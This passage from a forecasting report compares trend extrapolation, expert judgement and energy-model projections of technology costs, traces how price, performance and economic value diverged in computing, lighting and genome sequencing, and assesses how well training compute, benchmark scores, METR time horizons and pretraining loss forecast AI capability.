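The trend-line method probably helped here. Solar costs had risen in the years before 2009, partly because materials became more expensive, and the fitted line treated the rise as temporary. A random walk with the same drift would have started from the higher cost and given a higher forecast for 2020.

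Farmer and Lafond forecast the price of solar modules, the panels without installation, starting from $0.82 per watt in 2013. They used 33 yearly changes, a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. With the correction for correlated shocks, those numbers imply that the price would halve by 2020, with a one-standard-deviation range of an 11% to 72% fall. Module prices in Australia fell 66% over those years, according to RenewEconomy, an energy news site. That is inside the range, but Australia is not a typical market because its fall was one of the steepest.

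The next test is in 2030. Nagy and colleagues forecast 2 cents for home solar systems that year, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. New utility-scale solar averaged 4.3 cents in 2024, according to IRENA (2025).

### Models against expert judgement

The usual alternative to extrapolation is to ask experts. Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested both approaches on six energy technologies. They took expert forecasts from various past years, generated model forecasts from the same period using Moore's and Wright's laws, and checked both against 2019 costs.

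The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did, and their central forecasts were closer to it. Meng and colleagues then produced forecasts for ten technologies in 2030, and the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'. Experts seem to be overconfident as well as less accurate. They can also share a bias for a long time. Farmer and Lafond point out that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades.

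A model needs data, though, and a new technology may have none. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method, used by Sievert and others, that draws on experts without asking them for costs. The experts rated how complex a technology's design was and how much customization it needed, and the researchers matched those ratings to the learning rates of existing technologies. For onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%.

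*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) added a comparison with the large energy models that inform climate policy. Nine modelling teams had produced 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and no projection reached 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. Over a decade, that rate cuts costs by about 80%, compared with 23% at the average projected rate.

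The comparison is somewhat unfair because the modellers intend these figures as projections, not forecasts. But governments plan with them, and the errors were all in one direction. Many of the models set a minimum cost for solar, and real costs have repeatedly fallen below those minimums. Way and colleagues think these limits are an important cause of the errors. A published forecast from 2010 that used plain Wright's law came much closer to the 2020 cost than any of the projections.

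Way and colleagues also ran hindcasts of a Wright's law model with random shocks. For solar, wind and batteries, most later costs fell within the 95% ranges. Forecasts were less accurate for electrolyzers, machines that make hydrogen from water, because the data covered a short period and were volatile, though the model's ranges for them were very wide. The hindcasts used the amount of each technology that people actually installed later, and the forecasts to 2050 also assume a level of deployment. Even with a fixed path of rapid deployment, the 95% range for solar electricity in 2050 is about $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour.

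### When the trend itself changes

In the comparison by Meng and colleagues, every method underestimated progress for almost every technology. If the errors were random and independent, some technologies should have progressed more slowly than forecast. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was structural change across the whole energy sector, driven by government policies and by social and market forces.

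The random walk can't represent a change like that, because it assumes that the true drift stays the same forever. Shocks can permanently raise or lower the cost, but they don't change how fast it tends to fall afterwards. The formula also gives a narrower range when past growth was smoother, so a change in drift lands further outside that range. For a series that has doubled every year for 20 years with a K of 0.1, the five-year range is 1.3 times either way. If the series starts tripling every year instead, the forecast will be too low by a factor of 7.6 after five years, an error of eight standard deviations.

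Using only recent data helps a forecaster catch up. Three years after the change, an average of the last five yearly changes would put growth at 2.5-fold a year, while an average of the last 20 would still put it at 2.1-fold. But the shorter window makes the trend error larger whenever nothing has changed. Farmer and Lafond tested windows of 4 to 16 years, and the longest gave the smallest errors, as expected if drifts are stable. They acknowledge that some of their series contain clear breaks. Those breaks increased the measured errors but were not large or common enough to make forecasting impossible.

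That result is an average over many technologies, and an individual technology can still depart sharply from its past trend. *From Sputnik to Starship* reports a statistical test suggesting that the cost of space launches began falling faster with experience in about 2010. Its central forecast therefore projects payload growth from 2010 onwards, and the forecast cost of reaching orbit falls from about $3,800 per kilogram today to $300 in 2040. A forecaster in 2010 would have had only the older, slower trend to extend. AI forecasters faced the same difficulty in 2024, shortly before the ECI began rising faster.

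The form of the model is also uncertain. *The structure of technological learning* shows that forecasts for electrolyzers can differ materially at the same learning rate, depending on whether the forecaster assumes that experience with one type or in one region lowers costs for other types or regions. The variance formula does not account for this choice or for a change in trend, so its ranges are best read as a lower bound on the uncertainty.

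## Did inputs, prices, performance and economic value move together in earlier technologies?

Inputs, prices, performance and economic value usually moved in the same direction, but at very different speeds, and the economic gains sometimes came decades after the technical ones. The histories of computing, artificial light, genome sequencing and five fields that depend on heavy computation show how well one kind of metric indicated another.

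### Computing

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) collected price and performance data on 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to modern PCs. He measured computing power in multiples of what a person can do by hand, with one unit defined as adding two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplying them in 80 seconds. The cost of a computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006, and nearly all of that fall came after 1945.

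This table shows how the median device changed each year from one period to the next, with Nordhaus's logarithmic rates converted to ordinary percentages.

| Periods compared | Computing power | Clock speed | Cost per computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s to 1950s | +60% | +24% | −32% |
| 1950s to 1960s | +55% | +26% | −35% |
| 1960s to 1970s | +28% | +14% | −27% |
| 1970s to 1980s | +8% | +4% | −25% |
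| 1980s to 1990s | +71% | +35% | −52% |
| 1990s to 2000–06 | +44% | +32% | −45% |

Growth in the three columns speeds up and slows down at roughly the same times, but no column is a good substitute for another. Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, always grew more slowly than computing power. The gap averaged about 10% a year from 1938 to 2006, which compounds to a factor of several hundred. Between the 1970s and the 1980s, the typical machine hardly got faster while computation got much cheaper, probably because small personal computers had entered the sample.

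The number of transistors on a chip, the best-known metric in computing, grew more steadily than any of these. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, predicted in 1965 that it would double every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. This is the original Moore's law, after which the general rule about costs is named. Doubling every two years means growing 41% a year, and chips kept close to that pace for more than four decades after 1971. A forecast of a typical computer's power based on that pace would have been far too high in one decade and too low in the next.

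Benchmarks also gave different rates of progress. Nordhaus compared two tests on the same 30 personal computers, released over 11 months in 1998 and 1999. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.96, so the tests ranked the machines almost identically. Yet performance per dollar rose 27% a year on one test and 46% on the other.

### The effort behind Moore's law

The steady growth in transistor counts required a rapidly growing number of researchers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

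The 2017 working-paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* estimates research effort by adding up research spending at about 40 chip companies and equipment makers, then dividing by the average wage of highly educated workers. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired, not a count of actual people. It grew about 7% a year from 1971 to 2014. Other ways of deciding which spending to include give increases of between 8-fold and 26-fold. Intel's own effort rose almost 350-fold, but that is a poor guide to the industry's growth because Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the total in 1971.

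Chip density kept growing at the same rate while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so each researcher contributed one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate as before. Research on better corn seed likewise rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, while yields kept growing at a roughly steady rate.

The conclusion that research became less productive depends on treating every doubling as the same amount of progress. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors on a chip about 3 million times, so each researcher was adding far more transistors in 2014 than in 1971. Both descriptions are correct, but percentage growth is more useful for extrapolating an exponential trend because it shows what continuing the trend will cost. A chart of transistor counts alone does not show that the trend depended on research budgets growing faster than the economy, which could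 not continue forever.

### The productivity paradox

Computing costs fell steeply for about half a century before economists could find much effect on productivity. They call this the productivity paradox. As late as 1996, Bresnahan and Gordon wrote in *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"* that there was little evidence of productivity growth from personal computers. They thought increasingly complex software was using up much of the extra speed and memory, with only minor benefits for the average user.

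Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, cite studies in which information technology accounts for nearly all of the late-1990s improvement in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. In another study they cite, it accounts for more than a third of all productivity growth since 1974.

One reason for the delay is that computers at first made up very little of the economy's capital. Computers, software and office equipment were 0.1% of the American capital stock in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000, according to Nordhaus. To a first approximation, an improvement in one kind of capital benefits the economy in proportion to that kind's share of the total, so the same yearly improvement in computers would have helped 23 times as much in 2000 as in 1945.

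The other reason is that a new product often needs further inventions and new habits before it is worth much. Bresnahan and Gordon give the example of cars, which were far less useful before there were good roads, service stations and suburbs. Computers needed software, and companies had to reorganise work around them. These changes can take much longer than the original invention.

The length of the lag depends on the starting point, and the price series doesn't show which starting point is right. The lag was about 50 years counting from the break in computing costs around 1945, 25 from the first microprocessor in 1971, and 15 from the IBM PC in 1981.

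The link between cheaper computing and productivity also did not last. Productivity growth slowed in many countries from the mid-2000s, while computing costs kept falling. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) took new chip types and cloud computing into account and found that the cost of computation fell rapidly, with no slowdown until the mid-2010s. Productivity forecasts based on computing costs would have been too optimistic for about a decade.

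The official figures may omit some of the gain. The US government's price index for computers and peripherals fell about 17% a year relative to other prices between 1969 and 2004, while Nordhaus's estimate of the cost of computation fell about 40% a year over nearly the same period. Over 35 years, a 17% annual decline reduces the price about 700-fold, and a 40% annual decline reduces it about 50-million-fold.

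Error explains only part of the difference. Official indices tracked the prices of components, while Nordhaus tracked the cost of completing a set of calculations, and a computer does more than calculate. The processor accounted for $218 of the $809 price of a Dell desktop in late 2005. The rest paid for parts such as the disk drive and case, which probably got cheaper much more slowly.

### Lighting

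Economic statistics missed even more of the progress in artificial light. *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (Nordhaus, 1994) compared the cost of light itself with a conventional price index for lighting. Since the start of the nineteenth century, conventional indices had overstated the growth in price by a factor of between 900 and 1,600, and therefore understated the growth in output by the same factor. This is an error of almost 4% a year over nearly two centuries.

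An error that small is easy to miss in any one year. Statisticians can follow the price of candles or lamp oil accurately and still fail to notice that people have switched to something that gives more light for the money. Bresnahan and Gordon point out that the official consumer price index often added new products many years after they went on sale, after much of their early improvement had already happened. It also left out benefits such as the time saved by no longer trimming wicks.

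Fouquet and Pearson (2012), in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, estimated the price and use of light in Britain over three centuries. In 1800 the average person used 1,100 lumen-hours a year, equivalent to burning one wax candle for about 85 hours. A million lumen-hours cost £8,000 in 1800, £250 in 1900 and £2.50 in 2000, all in 2000 prices. Their figures imply these yearly changes:

| Metric, per person except price | 1800–1900 | 1900–2000 |
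|---|---|---|
| Price of light | −3.4% | −4.5% |
| Light used | +5.6% | +4.0% |
| Spending on light | +2.0% | −0.7% |
| Income | +0.6% | +1.7% |

Spending on lighting, the closest equivalent to an industry's revenue, was a poor guide to progress. It rose from about £9 a person in 1800 to £64 in 1900, then fell to about £33 in 2000, even though people were using 50 times as much light as in 1900. Spending tracked the spread of lighting fairly well only while demand grew faster than prices fell.

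The response of demand to lower prices also changed. Fouquet and Pearson estimate that a 10% fall in price led to about 17% more use in the 1860s, but only 5% to 7% more for most of the twentieth century. They acknowledge that these estimates could be artefacts of their method, but the totals in the table support the general pattern. A forecaster in 1900 who assumed that demand would keep responding as strongly as it had in the 1860s would have predicted far too much lighting use.

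The closest metric to performance in lighting is efficiency, the light produced per unit of energy. Our World in Data's *Light at Night* gives an average of 30 lumen-hours per kilowatt-hour in 1700 and 25,000 in 2000, a rise of about 2.3% a year. The price of light fell faster, by about 3% a year between 1711 and 2000, because energy also became cheaper. Most of the efficiency gain came from changing the source of light. Candles improved less than threefold in two centuries, while the switches to gas and then to electricity each brought roughly a tenfold gain.

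Even a major invention took a long time to affect the average price of light. Fouquet and Pearson found that electric bulbs, which went on sale around 1880, did not become cheaper to use than gas until the 1920s. Gas companies had responded to the competition with a much better lamp that used a glowing mantle instead of a bare flame. Anyone tracking only the average price would have had little warning that electricity was about to replace gas.

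The price also seems to have fallen more slowly in recent years. If it had kept falling by 4.5% a year, as it did in the twentieth century, it would have dropped from £2.50 in 2000 to about £0.87 in 2023. Our World in Data, using a newer version of the series, reports £2.15 for 2023. Revisions may explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

### Genome sequencing and new medicines

Sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in September 2001 and about $500 in 2022, according to DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*. The cost fell by an average of about 44% a year, slower than the 57% in Farmer and Lafond's 2015 paper, which could include only the earlier years. The steepest drop came in 2008, when the cost fell from about $3 million in January to no more than $750,000 by October.

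The National Human Genome Research Institute, the American agency that produced these figures, attributes the change to a new generation of machines. It includes labour, chemicals and equipment in the cost but leaves out most of the analysis, such as assembling the sequence, finding variants and working out what they mean. Doctors and drug companies need this analysis to use a sequence, so the price of a useful result must have fallen by less than the headline figure.

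The working paper of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* finds very little trend since 1970 in the number of new drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, although 2014 and 2015 were among the best years. Research effort in the drug industry rose ninefold over the same period. Approvals per unit of research effort fell by a factor of 11 up to 2007 and then partly recovered, leaving a fivefold decline by 2014.

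Cheap sequencing came too late to account for most of the drugs in that recovery. Development usually takes around a decade, so many of the drugs approved by 2015 were already in development before 2008. For the same reason, the data end too early for the flat record to show that sequencing failed to help. A count of approvals also gives a breakthrough cancer treatment the same weight as a minor addition to a crowded market.

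Sequencing is only one step in finding a drug. Companies still need to identify a target, design a molecule and run clinical trials, all of which cost money even when sequencing is cheap. The price of sequencing was therefore a poor guide to how many medicines would follow, although it was an excellent guide to how much sequencing a laboratory could afford.

### Fields that run on computing power

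Thompson and colleagues measured how much better computers got at five tasks as people used more computing power. This is the closest historical parallel to forecasting AI capability from training compute.

| Field | Yearly growth in computing power | Gain from ten times more computing power | Share of variation explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 38% | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
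| Go | 95% | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather, three days ahead | About 50% | Error smaller by 0.33°F | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | 145% | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration at BP | 70% | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 33 |

In each field they fitted the same kind of line:

performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)

Here b is the performance gain from a tenfold increase in computing power, so steady gains need exponentially more computing power. For chess, a is 1,078 and b is 242, with computing power measured in positions examined per second. The formula gives a program a rating of 2,530 at 1 million positions a second, 2,772 at 10 million and 3,014 at 100 million.

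This is because each extra move that a chess program looks ahead multiplies the number of possible positions. With ten options at every turn, there are 10,000 positions four moves ahead and a million six moves ahead. Similarly, weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes, and halving the length, width and height of each box takes eight times as much computation.

Because computing power grew exponentially, performance improved at a fairly steady rate. Computing power for chess grew 38% a year, or tenfold about every seven years, so the formula implies a gain of 34 Elo points a year. Chess programs actually gained about 38. The error in the American weather agency's three-day temperature forecasts fell by 2.8°F, from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. Computing power for forecasting grew 50% a year over those 45 years, or nearly eight factors of ten, which implies an improvement of 2.6°F.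 Both formulas were fitted to the full record, so this agreement does not count as a hindcast.

How large these gains seem depends partly on the scale. A chess player who is 242 Elo points stronger than an opponent should score about 80% against them, or four points for every one the opponent gets. Another 242 points raises that ratio to about 16 to 1. Steady gains in Elo points therefore mean exponential growth in the ratio of scores.

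IBM's Deep Blue team used such a relationship to plan ahead. They estimated that every tenfold increase in speed would add 200 Elo points, and used this to work out what hardware they needed to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The machine won in 1997. Thompson and colleagues later found a similar gain, 242 points, over the whole history of computer chess.

Go was harder to predict. In 1997 an astrophysicist told the *New York Times* that computers might need a hundred years or more to beat humans at it, but AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 19 years later. Computing power explains only about half the variation in the strength of Go programs. An algorithm introduced in 2006 made programs much stronger, and a forecast based on hardware alone would have missed that jump.

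The percentages in the table probably overstate the role of hardware, because software improved over the same period as computing power and performance. Thompson and colleagues cite a test suggesting that a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 PC would have played at Kasparov's level, several years before Deep Blue reached that level with far more computing power. They count the algorithms needed to use extra computing power as part of computing power's contribution, which makes sense for explaining past progress but makes it harder to predict what faster chips alone would achieve.

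They do have evidence that the effect is causal. The weather agency, for example, can run a model for two hours instead of one and see whether the forecast improves, and it uses such tests to justify buying bigger computers.

The results for protein folding and oil are much weaker. Only 5 of about 200 papers on protein folding reported enough information to estimate computing power, and the yearly growth rate of that computing power is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For oil, Thompson and colleagues started with four companies and dropped three because the data were too sparse or unreliable. At the remaining company, BP, drilling became harder as the easy wells ran out, which alone would have lowered the success rate by 14 percentage points a year. Taken at face value, computing growth of 70% a year would add back only about 10 points, so BP's success rate would have fallen even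 as its computers improved.

### Which metrics moved first

Price or computing power usually gave the earliest warning, and broad economic statistics came last.

| Technology | Early sign | What followed later | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Falling cost per computation, from about 1945 | Measured productivity gains in the late 1990s | About 50 years, or 25 from the first microprocessor |
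| Lighting | The electric bulb, around 1880 | Electric light cheaper than gas | More than 40 years |
| Genome sequencing | The sharp fall in cost in 2008 | Growth in new medicines | Unknown; no clear rise by 2015 |
| Chess and weather | Growth in computing power | Better play and forecasts | Short enough for planners to estimate the gain in advance |

Conventional price indices never captured most of the improvement in lighting, so the lag for official statistics has no end date. The shortest lags were in chess and weather forecasting, where extra computing power can be applied directly to the task and performance has a clear score. Lags were longest where people first had to build networks, change how they worked or solve several other problems.

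Four chosen cases can illustrate this pattern, but they can't establish a typical lag or a rate for converting one metric into another. Like the cost records, they are biased towards successes. Hindsight can also influence the choice of starting date, which changes the lag for computing by 25 years. To estimate a typical lag, researchers would need to study many more technologies and decide, before looking at the outcomes, how to date the first sign.

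## How well does training compute forecast capability?

Training compute is an excellent guide to how well a model will predict text, a fair guide to its average test scores and a poor guide to how much useful work it will do. Forecasting capability from compute relies on more compute lowering the model's prediction error, lower error raising its test scores, and higher scores leading to more useful work. Such forecasts have become less reliable since 2024, because much of the recent improvement in AI did not come from larger training runs.

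### How fast training compute is growing

The fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI now reports for training compute is slightly faster than the four- to fivefold it reported in 2024.

The supply of AI chips has grown more slowly than training compute. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) estimates that the capacity sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest training run keeps growing fivefold a year, it will be 125 times larger after three years, while 3.3-fold growth would make the stock of chips 36 times larger. The largest run would need about three and a half times its present share of the world's AI chips, or would have to last longer. Developers can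 manage that for a few years but not indefinitely, so growth in training compute will probably have to slow unless chip production speeds up.

### From compute to prediction loss

In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge collection of text. Loss measures how badly it does this. It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that gives one correct token a probability of 50% and the next 10% scores 0.69 and 2.30, so its loss is 1.50. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so loss is also called log-perplexity. In this example perplexity is about 4.5, which means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.5 equally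 likely tokens.

Scaling laws are formulas that relate loss to the size of a training run. The best known comes from a 2022 paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of training tokens. E is the lowest loss any model could reach, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the loss added by limited model size and limited data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406, B at 411, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D.

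The formula gives a loss of 1.94 for a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Ten times as much compute, split evenly between a larger model and more data, lowers the loss to 1.86, and another factor of ten lowers it to 1.81. Each tenfold increase removes about 29% of the remaining loss above the floor.

OpenAI showed that such a law can produce an accurate forecast. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 describes fitting a scaling law to small models, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and using it to predict GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code. The team made the prediction shortly after training began, without using any partial results, and the final loss matched it almost exactly. Few of the cost forecasts for other technologies were this accurate when extrapolating so far. But outsiders could not have repeated the forecast, because OpenAI did not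 disclose how much compute it had used.

A scaling law holds only while the training method stays the same. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. That takes nearly the same compute as the 70-billion-parameter example above, but the formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99 instead of 1.94. The floor is also uncertain. Epoch AI researchers refitted the DeepMind data in 2024 and estimated it at 1.82, so a model at 1.86 would be much closer to the limit than the original figure implied.

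### From loss to test results

A smooth fall in loss can produce an uneven rise in test scores. Most benchmarks have a floor and a ceiling, so scores tend to follow an S-curve as compute grows. On such a curve, five models at equal steps of improvement might score 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. A forecaster who has seen only the first two scores can't easily tell that the next model will score 38 points higher.

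David Owen tested how well training compute predicts benchmark scores in a 2024 paper, *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, using eleven model architectures across five orders of magnitude of compute. For a tenfold increase in compute, forecasts of the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, missed by 6 percentage points on average. Forecasts for individual BIG-Bench tasks missed by 18 points. Errors on separate tasks partly cancel in an average, so compute predicted general ability more accurately than it predicted any one skill.

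The GPT-4 report also has mixed results. OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict its pass rate on a set of programming problems. On another task, earlier models had got worse as they got bigger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Later work has improved some of these forecasts without making them dependable. In 2024, Meta used small models to predict how likely its largest Llama 3.1 model would be to give the correct answers to a set of science questions, then converted that likelihood into a score. The forecast covered four orders of magnitude of compute and was only slightly too low. But Meta was predicting its own model, trained on its own data, which removes much of the uncertainty an outsider would face. A 2025 review by Nicholas Lourie and colleagues also found that scores followed a simple scaling law closely on only 39% of the tasks they examined.

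### Compute and time horizons

METR's time horizon has no ceiling at 100%, so it avoids the S-curve of capped benchmark scores. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) studies how the time horizon depends on compute and what would happen to it if compute grew more slowly.

Their model has two equations. Time horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by an algorithmic factor A:

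Y = F(A × C)

If better algorithms triple A, a model gets the same result from a third of the compute. The second equation makes algorithmic progress depend on E, the compute that a developer spends on experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve, and λ describes how much extra experiments help. In the long run, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If experiments and training grow together, slower growth in a company's compute slows progress from both. Whitfill and colleagues conclude that the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of time horizons.

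As historical evidence, they estimated OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025 from its tax filings and Epoch AI data, then compared it with METR's results for OpenAI models. Both grew roughly exponentially. This is weak evidence for the model because any two series that grow exponentially will fit a power law, as with Sahal's identity.

A better test varies compute while holding the training method fixed. Whitfill and colleagues did this with two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in size. For the Qwen models, they inferred time horizons from benchmark scores. They measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They then fitted

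log Y = constant + γ × log C

with a separate constant for each combination of model family and benchmark, and a single slope γ for all 30 data points. Compute explained 91% of the variation that the constants left over.

The points levelled off somewhat at the top, perhaps because of how Meta trained the Llama models. Meta used the same text for all three sizes (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters), so the smallest had far more data than was efficient for its size. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues used the DeepMind formula to calculate each model's loss, then found the least compute that could have reached it. With 15 trillion tokens and the constants above, the smallest Llama used about twice that minimum, while the 70-billion model was within about 3% of its own. The correction widens the compute gap between those two models, which removes some of the apparent levelling-off, and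 it raised the share explained to 95%.

The estimated slope is 0.454, so ten times more training compute multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8 if algorithms stay the same. Epoch AI puts compute growth at fourfold to sixfold a year, which would multiply horizons by 12 to 26 over four years. The effect of algorithmic progress is much more uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that it was worth a 3.5-fold increase in compute each year, but their 95% interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold.

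The paper describes the evidence as consistent with its theory but not decisive, since it covers only two model families. A curve that allowed for diminishing returns fitted slightly better than the straight line. A close fit within a family of existing models also doesn't test whether earlier data would have predicted later results, as a hindcast would.

### What a slower build-out would do

To forecast the effect of a slowdown, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's 2025 projections of its compute spending. Under those projections, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. The researchers assumed that the slower rate of 2029 to 2030 would continue afterwards, and compared the results with an extension of the historical trend.

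| Milestone | Delay caused by slower compute growth |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success, with diminishing returns | 7 years |

More distant milestones have longer delays because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. If growth halves after two years, a milestone three years away on the old trend takes four years, a delay of one year. A milestone six years away takes ten, a delay of four.

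These delays depend heavily on the assumption that only experimental compute improves algorithms. If human researchers also improve them, Whitfill and colleagues calculate that halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But if algorithms kept improving 3.5-fold a year regardless of compute, halving the logarithmic growth rate of training compute from its present fivefold a year would reduce horizon growth by only about 28%. The model also excludes the possibility that AI systems speed up algorithmic research without much more compute, and AI now does a growing share of that research.

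### From test results to useful work

No formula comparable to a scaling law connects test results with useful work. Training compute also doesn't show which skills a developer prioritised, so even a good forecast of general capability leaves open which tasks a model will do well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated a single capability score for each of 179 models. Claude models did better than their scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming, and several did worse on GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images.

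Loss has the same limitation. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI found that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The link between loss and useful work is known only in hindsight. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI now expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. That forecast will be hard to score unless someone specifies in advance which capabilities count.

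### Why compute has become a weaker guide

Reinforcement learning was the first development to weaken the link between training compute and capability. In this later stage of training, a model attempts problems and is adjusted according to how well it did. This can add a lot of capability for the compute it uses, especially in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The resulting reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question, and training compute does not include that extra compute.

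The best score on the ECI began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI, and growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. Epoch AI notes that this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. Both measures rely on tests with clear right answers, so they could share a flaw that exaggerates the change. Still, a forecaster looking only at the steady growth in training compute would not have seen the change coming.

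GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is the clearest single case of training compute ranking models wrongly. It was a very large model that was not trained to reason at length. Ho and colleagues gave it a capability score of 2.09, above GPT-4o at 1.77 but below o1 at 2.28, o3 at 2.51 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI judged in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so ranking the two by compute would probably have put the weaker model first. Compute was a better guide for GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, since neither was trained to reason at length and the larger model scored higher.

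Better methods also increase the capability that a given amount of compute produces. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of training recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. They found that better data had reduced the compute needed for a given test result 12-fold, and better model designs 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the compute needed fell about 44-fold over the period, nearly halving each year. Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the gains at frontier scale could be different.

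Outsiders rarely know how much compute went into training a frontier model, and their estimates can be far off. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI puts GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵. If the largest training runs had grown fivefold a year from there, they would have reached 2.5 × 10²⁷ by early 2026, so most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 4% of that amount.

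Anthropic said it trained most of this year's Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). According to the same report, McCandlish said that outsiders had overestimated Anthropic's compute and that compute tracks the frontier less closely than people expect. He attributed many recent gains to algorithms and expects progress to speed up further as AI takes over more of the research. The FLOPs figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Vladimir Nesov replied to that post that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more, so the disclosure doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering at the frontier.

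### OpenAI's case for perplexity

Loss avoids one weakness of compute because it reflects better data and algorithms as well as bigger training runs. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on 22 November that AI developers use loss as a shared measure of progress (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). He argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large amount of data, and that other techniques mainly put that intelligence to use.

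To support the proposal, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code that the models had not seen in training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. A fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. This small rise can reflect a large change in ability because much of any text is easy to predict, and the remaining errors are concentrated in the hard parts.

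Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people, with adequate safeguards before each step, and suggested perplexity as the measure.

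Loss has practical advantages for forecasting capability: it is available as soon as pretraining ends, before the model becomes a product, and it has no 100% ceiling, unlike a benchmark score. It can also show changes that compute would miss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and finds that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

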